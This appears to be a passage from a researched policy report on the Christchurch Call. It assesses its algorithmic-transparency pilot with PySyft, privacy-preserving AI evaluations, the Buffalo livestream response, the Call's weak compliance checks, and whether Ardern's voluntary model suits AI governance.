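Even complete logs would mostly show what people saw and clicked on, and people's behaviour online has many causes besides the recommender, which is why GPAI had wanted an experiment. PySyft could be used for one if a platform that had already tested two versions of its recommender on different users loaded the records and let outsiders compare the groups, though getting a platform to supply those records is the obstacle.

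OpenMined concluded more boldly in its case study that "privacy, security, and IP are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. This is a reasonable reading for common content, since two companies let outsiders analyse sensitive data, but protecting privacy still makes the answers less accurate for rare content. OpenMined also acknowledged that PySyft was still under development and not yet ready for pilots on private data without the organisation's help.

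Most of the praise comes from people close to the project. The four researchers who wrote the technical report were outsiders to LinkedIn and Dailymotion, but Wagh and colleagues list all four as OpenMined staff or affiliates, though they may have joined later. Beers and Toner work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early funding and support. A test by researchers with no stake in the software would be more convincing, though these ties don't make the figures wrong.

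### A second phase, and a move into AI testing

The technical report recommended studying more platforms, following content as it spreads between them, and adding other data to learn about real-world effects. The organisers of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris chose the Initiative as one of 50 projects to showcase. The Paris Peace Forum's entry, *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025), expresses hope that future phases will turn the Initiative into a global research network. No second phase appears to have begun by December 2026.

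PySyft has also been used to test AI models. An AI company may not want to hand over its model, and an evaluator may not want to reveal the test questions, because the company could train the model on them or because the questions themselves are dangerous. In 2024 OpenMined and staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried out a secure enclave as a solution. This is a protected part of a computer's hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and hides its contents even from the computer's owner.

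*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing time. The model and the "secret" dataset were both stand-ins. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the dataset was five rows of public biology questions. The trial showed that two organisations could work through the procedure together, but neither had anything to lose if the protection failed.

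That changed in August 2026, when Google DeepMind let Singapore's AI Safety Institute and a group called AVERI test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with unpublished prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and Google could not see the prompts. In March, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also agreed to research such methods with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

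In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined thanked Ardern and the Christchurch Call, among others, for early funding and support. The Call's money therefore helped develop software that AI companies and governments now use, although many others also funded it over nearly a decade.

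## Is the Christchurch Call a good model for governing AI, as Ardern argues?

The Call is a reasonable model for a few narrow tasks in AI governance, such as warning other companies quickly when terrorists misuse a system, but a weak one for anything its members would find burdensome. They can ignore their promises, and nobody reliably reports it when they do.

### Ardern's 2023 article

Ardern made her case in The Washington Post on 9 June 2023, a few months after leaving office. In *There's a model for governing AI*, Ardern (2023) wrote "I'm no AI expert" and said she would address how people should develop oversight rather than what it should include. She therefore didn't have to say which AI risks matter most or which rules would reduce them, but her argument depends heavily on whether the Call's process works.

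Ardern first argues that AI is changing too fast for "any single regulatory fix", in a passage reproduced in NZEDGE's *Jacinda Ardern Says There's a Model to Govern AI*. She says solutions therefore have to work across borders and adapt to new problems. Governments cannot manage this alone, she argues, so developers have to share the responsibility.

She then offers the Call as proof that this kind of cooperation is possible. Existing institutions were not equipped for the problem in 2019, so New Zealand and France brought governments, companies and civil society together within two months. Leaders have since met every year to set priorities, and officials run working groups in between. Her main example of a result is the new crisis protocols, which "enabled companies to stop the 2022 Buffalo attack livestream within two minutes". She concludes that the Call's most useful contribution to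 the AI debate may be "the model itself".

The speed of AI is a good reason for cooperation, but it doesn't show that it should be voluntary. A law can set general duties and let a regulator update the details. Ardern does not reject regulation, and governments agree to consider it under the Call. But in her article she writes much more about bringing people together than about what happens when one of them breaks a promise.

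### The AI companies join

OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Call at its Paris summit on 10 November 2023, endorsing a text that Ardern and Macron had drawn up for services that host other people's posts. The text's promises on uploads and livestreams have little to do with chatbot makers, but those on research, public reporting and crisis cooperation are more relevant.

Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* reports that the summit's leaders warned that "without safeguards, it is inevitable advanced AI capabilities will be weaponized" by terrorists. One concern was that terrorists could use AI to alter material enough to get past hash matching. *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* (Witton, 2023) reports that members promised to help identify and counter terrorist abuse of AI. They also pledged US$1.3 million in funding and technical support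 to turn the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes into a global research network.

Ardern told Axios that AI companies were being more open than social media companies had been. She described the older approach as "harm first, retrofit solutions later", and proposed to "crowd-source the red-teaming" of AI models, which means having many people try to provoke faults in a model so that its developer can fix them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had "a lot to learn" about suppressing terrorist content. He also said its most important safety strategy was to release its technology gradually as it improved. This resembles the approach Ardern criticised more than either of them acknowledged, because a company that learns from releases will discover some harms only after they have happened.

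Elevate, the foundation's test of 11 chatbots, is the closest the Call has come to the red-teaming Ardern proposed. The Christchurch Call says the foundation's partnership with ROOST is also meant to develop ways to steer users away from terrorist content. Both projects could be useful, but neither tests whether a voluntary coalition can get an AI company to do something it doesn't want to do.

Ardern's involvement in AI now goes beyond the Call. In March 2026 she took an unpaid seat on the Global Advisory Council of LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. In LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand, joins* (2026), she rejects the "false debate" in which people must choose between technological progress and safety. She says society can benefit from AI "while avoiding its risks", but does not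 name the risks.

She has been more specific about work. At a business software conference in 2025, she argued that people fear losing their jobs to AI partly because earlier changes failed them, according to TechRadar's *Former New Zealand Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern says we should reframe how*. She appears to have said little in public about whether people could lose control of advanced AI, or whether companies should slow its development. Her seat on LawZero's advisory council suggests that she takes such dangers seriously, but it is weak evidence of what she thinks about any one of them.

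### Did the protocols stop the Buffalo livestream?

Twitch, which Amazon owns, cut off the Buffalo gunman's broadcast less than two minutes after he began shooting. Fortune (2022) compared this with the 17 minutes Facebook took in 2019, but that figure is the length of the whole Christchurch broadcast. The whole Buffalo broadcast lasted up to 25 minutes, with the violence only at the end, according to *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a review by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

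Ofcom's timeline also conflicts with Ardern's explanation. GIFCT, the industry body whose crisis protocol works alongside the Call's, activated that protocol about two hours after the Buffalo attack. Twitch had already cut the stream by then, so neither GIFCT's alert nor the hashes its members then shared could have stopped it. Ofcom says Twitch's own moderation helped it act quickly, through automated detection, round-the-clock review and urgent handling of user reports. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later told a GZERO Media audience that the protocol puts companies and governments "on call like doctors", so that everyone hears of a shooting immediately, but in Buffalo the alert came late.

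The Call may still have helped indirectly. Amazon, Twitch's owner, endorsed it in 2019, including its commitments on livestreaming, and many services tightened their rules after Christchurch and other broadcast attacks. But it's hard to know whether Twitch would have acted more slowly without the Call.

Ardern also said the protocols helped companies "quickly remove footage from many platforms". Ofcom found that at most 28 people watched the stream live, yet millions saw copies. Over the next day or so, GIFCT's members added about 870 distinct items to their shared database, 130 of them videos. People got around the database by posting links on large platforms to copies on smaller ones, most of which did not belong to GIFCT and could not use it. Within five days, the counter-terrorism group Tech Against Terrorism had found 105 unique copies of the video and the gunman's manifesto across 26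 platforms.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published her own investigation in October 2022. According to BuzzFeed News, it found that Meta had automatically removed roughly a million pieces of content related to the shooting. Investigators still found the video 17 times on Reddit, seven times on Instagram and twice on Twitter. These counts are minimums and don't measure how many people watched, but they are hard to reconcile with Axios' description of a "comprehensive takedown". James and the state's governor, Kathy Hochul, concluded that "two minutes is still too much". They asked state lawmakers to criminalise graphic images or videos created by a perpetrator, and to penalise anyone who reshares them.

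When a gunman in Memphis broadcast part of a shooting on Facebook that September, GIFCT activated the same protocol, but the footage spread much less than the Buffalo footage. Ofcom concluded that industry responses seemed to have "played very little role in determining spread", and suggested that the Buffalo footage spread further because of the gunman's ideology and a small group of dedicated supporters. Yet Ofcom also credits the Call, GIFCT and similar bodies with a "notable impact" in reducing the spread of attack footage since 2019. Both findings could be true if the protocols help members remove copies, but the number of copies depends mostly on how many people want to share them.

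Some critics doubt that the Call deserves credit even for that. *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call* (Howell, 2024) argues that most of the real gains came from the platforms. Google built one of the tools that the Call promoted to smaller sites, and Howell thinks Google would very likely have released it anyway. This is plausible, but Howell has no more evidence of what would have happened without the Call than Ardern does.

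Others point to the extremist material that people still upload, as does NE Global's *Countering online extremism online*. That shows the Call has not eliminated such content, but the Victoria University of Wellington working paper *Christchurch terrorist attack and Christchurch Call* argues that no government could do so without draconian censorship. A fairer test would be whether less of it now spreads, but the Buffalo figures can't show that.

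Ardern was less positive five months after her article. In Paris she said that after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, companies had often not "deployed appropriately" the crisis protocols. The Call had no power to stop the budget and job cuts that she said had led some companies to moderate less.

### Who checks the members?

Companies and governments that join the Call have "virtually no reporting requirements", as Axios points out, so a company can cut its moderation staff and still take credit for being a member. The Advisory Network, the Call's civil society body, has the job of checking on members.

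New Zealand and France ran a review about eighteen months after the Call's launch, published as *Christchurch Call community consultation*. The Christchurch Call Advisory Network began its first independent evaluation in 2022, sending surveys to supporters and doing its own desk research. Its *Christchurch Call evaluation report November 2023* (2023) describes the evaluation as a pilot covering a selective sample of governments and companies. The evaluation examined how the commitments had shaped these participants' policies and how the participants worked with the rest of the Call's community.

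The report's executive summary describes the Call favourably as an influential body that can bring groups together and "drive impact". But the report's sample is selective, so it cannot be used to judge how well the membership as a whole keeps its promises. Its coverage of companies seems particularly thin. Axios noted that a new progress report that month, apparently this one, included only Google and Microsoft.

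The evaluation also led the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, to leave the network on 9 November 2023, the day before the Paris summit. According to the project's statement, the network had finished reports on how well member states were complying, and senior staff in governments and companies objected. The network then heard that publishing the reports would lead some countries to stop engaging and make relations with others "more senior, more formal and more strained". A majority of its members voted not to publish them. Milton Mueller, the project's founder, said in Newstalk ZB's *'We weren't encouraged to criticise'* (2024) that India had not been honouring its commitments and that the reviewers "simply wrote that up".

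This is one side's account, and New Zealand and France do not appear to have published a detailed reply, but it is fairly measured. The project praised both governments' good faith and put some of the blame on other civil society groups, which it said withheld criticism to keep their access to officials. *Transparency—Like Charity—Begins at Home?* (Howell, 2024) argues from this episode that governments and civil society groups that hide their own failings cannot expect openness from AI developers.

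The closest thing to an official response is a Cabinet paper from that July, before the project left. DPMC's *Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content* (2023) says it can be hard to build enough trust within a volunteer network whose members have such different priorities. It also calls the network's close involvement "essential to the success of the Call". One could defend private criticism on the grounds that governments may stop talking to evaluators who criticise them publicly. But by keeping its criticism private, the network gave up bad publicity, which is about the only pressure left when there is no penalty for breaking a promise.

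### Who wrote the text, and who runs the foundation

Ardern's article describes New Zealand inviting industry, civil society and other governments to "agree on a set of actions". But Badiei (2024) writes in *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder* that governments negotiated the text with large technology companies, consulted civil society only once it was final, and allowed no changes. The two-month timetable probably explains some of this, but the Call was quick partly because it left civil society out of the drafting. This weakens Ardern's argument, since the Call isn't good evidence that the same process can be both quick and inclusive.

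New Zealand and France created the Advisory Network to correct the omission, and Badiei accepts that the Call has come a long way since. The network's co-chairs at the time, Badii, Rahman and Vaughan, were also positive about the 2022 leaders' summit. In *The Christchurch Call Leaders Summit 20 September 2022*, they praised its unscripted round table for recognising every part of the community.

The move to a private foundation in 2024 reopened the question of who should make the Call's decisions. Badiei wants the foundation to give civil society a defined role and eventually let the Call's community nominate and elect the board. The model is ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names. Wolbers also cites ICANN but is more concerned with funding, arguing that ending state funding keeps governments from dominating the Call and that companies have a reason to take it seriously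 if they help pay for it.

Wolbers expected the foundation's money to come from charities and from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, but relying on them would replace one kind of dependence with another. A company's funding also doesn't guarantee its compliance. In Wolbers's own example, Meta has given more than $280 million to its Oversight Board, where Wolbers used to work, and has followed 71% of the board's recommendations. An elected board would not force companies to comply either, but it would make it harder for funders to set the foundation's priorities.

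### From terrorist videos to AI

Even if the Call had worked as well as Ardern says, AI would be harder to govern this way. Nearly all the Call's members condemn footage of a massacre, and a company that removes it gives up very little. AI governance also has to deal with risks that experts dispute and products that companies are racing to sell. A company that delays a model for more safety tests may lose customers to a rival that does not, and that is when companies are least likely to keep a promise they can break without penalty.

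It is also harder to tell whether an AI company has kept its commitments. Anyone who finds the Christchurch video on a platform knows the platform missed it, but the public cannot see what a developer's private tests found. The Initiative's software lets outsiders study some private data, but only if the company approves their question.

Membership is another problem. Joining the Call means committing to human rights and an open internet, which Ardern told Axios "does complicate, in some cases, membership". She suggested that non-democracies could apply the standards without joining. A similar requirement for AI could exclude China, one of the main countries building advanced systems. After the Buffalo shooting, sites outside GIFCT kept copies of the attack video in circulation. A developer outside an AI agreement could do far more damage by releasing a dangerous model.

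Ash, who runs the foundation, argues that many of the problems people associate with AI are not new, because people who work to keep online platforms safe have long dealt with accountability and transparency too. He warns against neglecting existing forums while building new ones. This is a good argument for using the Call to deal with extremists' use of chatbots, because its members have years of relevant experience, but it is less persuasive for job losses or the control of very powerful systems, where they lack that experience.

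Governments now have stronger tools for governing AI than they did when Ardern wrote. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, like the Call, but six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026), a promise that is easier to check than most of the Call's.

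Voluntary cooperation and law can also work together. In its Cabinet paper, DPMC hoped that the EU would recognise the Call's protocols and tools as ways for platforms to reduce risk under its law on online services, the Digital Services Act. Companies and civil society would then help work out the methods, and the law would give companies a reason to use them. A similar arrangement for AI would keep the most useful part of Ardern's model without relying on goodwill.

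In April 2026, a group of academics suggested in The Conversation that New Zealand try Ardern's approach again. Lensen, Plaut and colleagues (2026), in *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?*, cited a survey in which nearly eight in ten New Zealanders had used AI tools in the past year, and said unease was growing too. By September, Lensen was among academics discussing a national AI office. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, reports that the researchers thought a global pact to restrain AI would be difficult to secure, and wanted New Zealand to concentrate on oversight at home and a stronger voice abroad. A smaller coalition of willing countries and companies could still agree on how to deal with deepfakes, for example, without first agreeing on whether to slow AI down.
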